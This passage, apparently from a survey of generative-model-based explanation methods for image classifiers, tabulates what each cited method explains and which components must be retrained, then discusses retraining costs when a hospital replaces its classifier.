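| Rombach and colleagues | The original, up to one layer | Factors of the autoencoder's code | The translator between the layer and the autoencoder |
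| Neukirch and colleagues | The original, at one layer | The classifier's own activations | The add-on to the diffusion model |
| Parekh and colleagues | A new classifier that imitates the original | The new classifier's concept activations | All three added modules |
| Fang and colleagues | Their own bottleneck model | Predictions from StyleGAN codes | None, as there is no separate network |
| Maksudov and colleagues | Only the autoencoder | Directions in its code | None, as there is no separate network |
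| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | The original, at one layer | Words in a description | Both copies of the language model |

If the hospital replaces its classifier, GenCBM and the chest x-ray vectors need no new training, but only because they don't explain the classifier. The other methods can keep any pretrained image generator they use, but they must retrain the translator. Neukirch and colleagues trained their add-on for 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors for each classifier, and each additional layer requires another add-on. They suggest that adapting an existing add-on to a new classifier could reduce the training needed.
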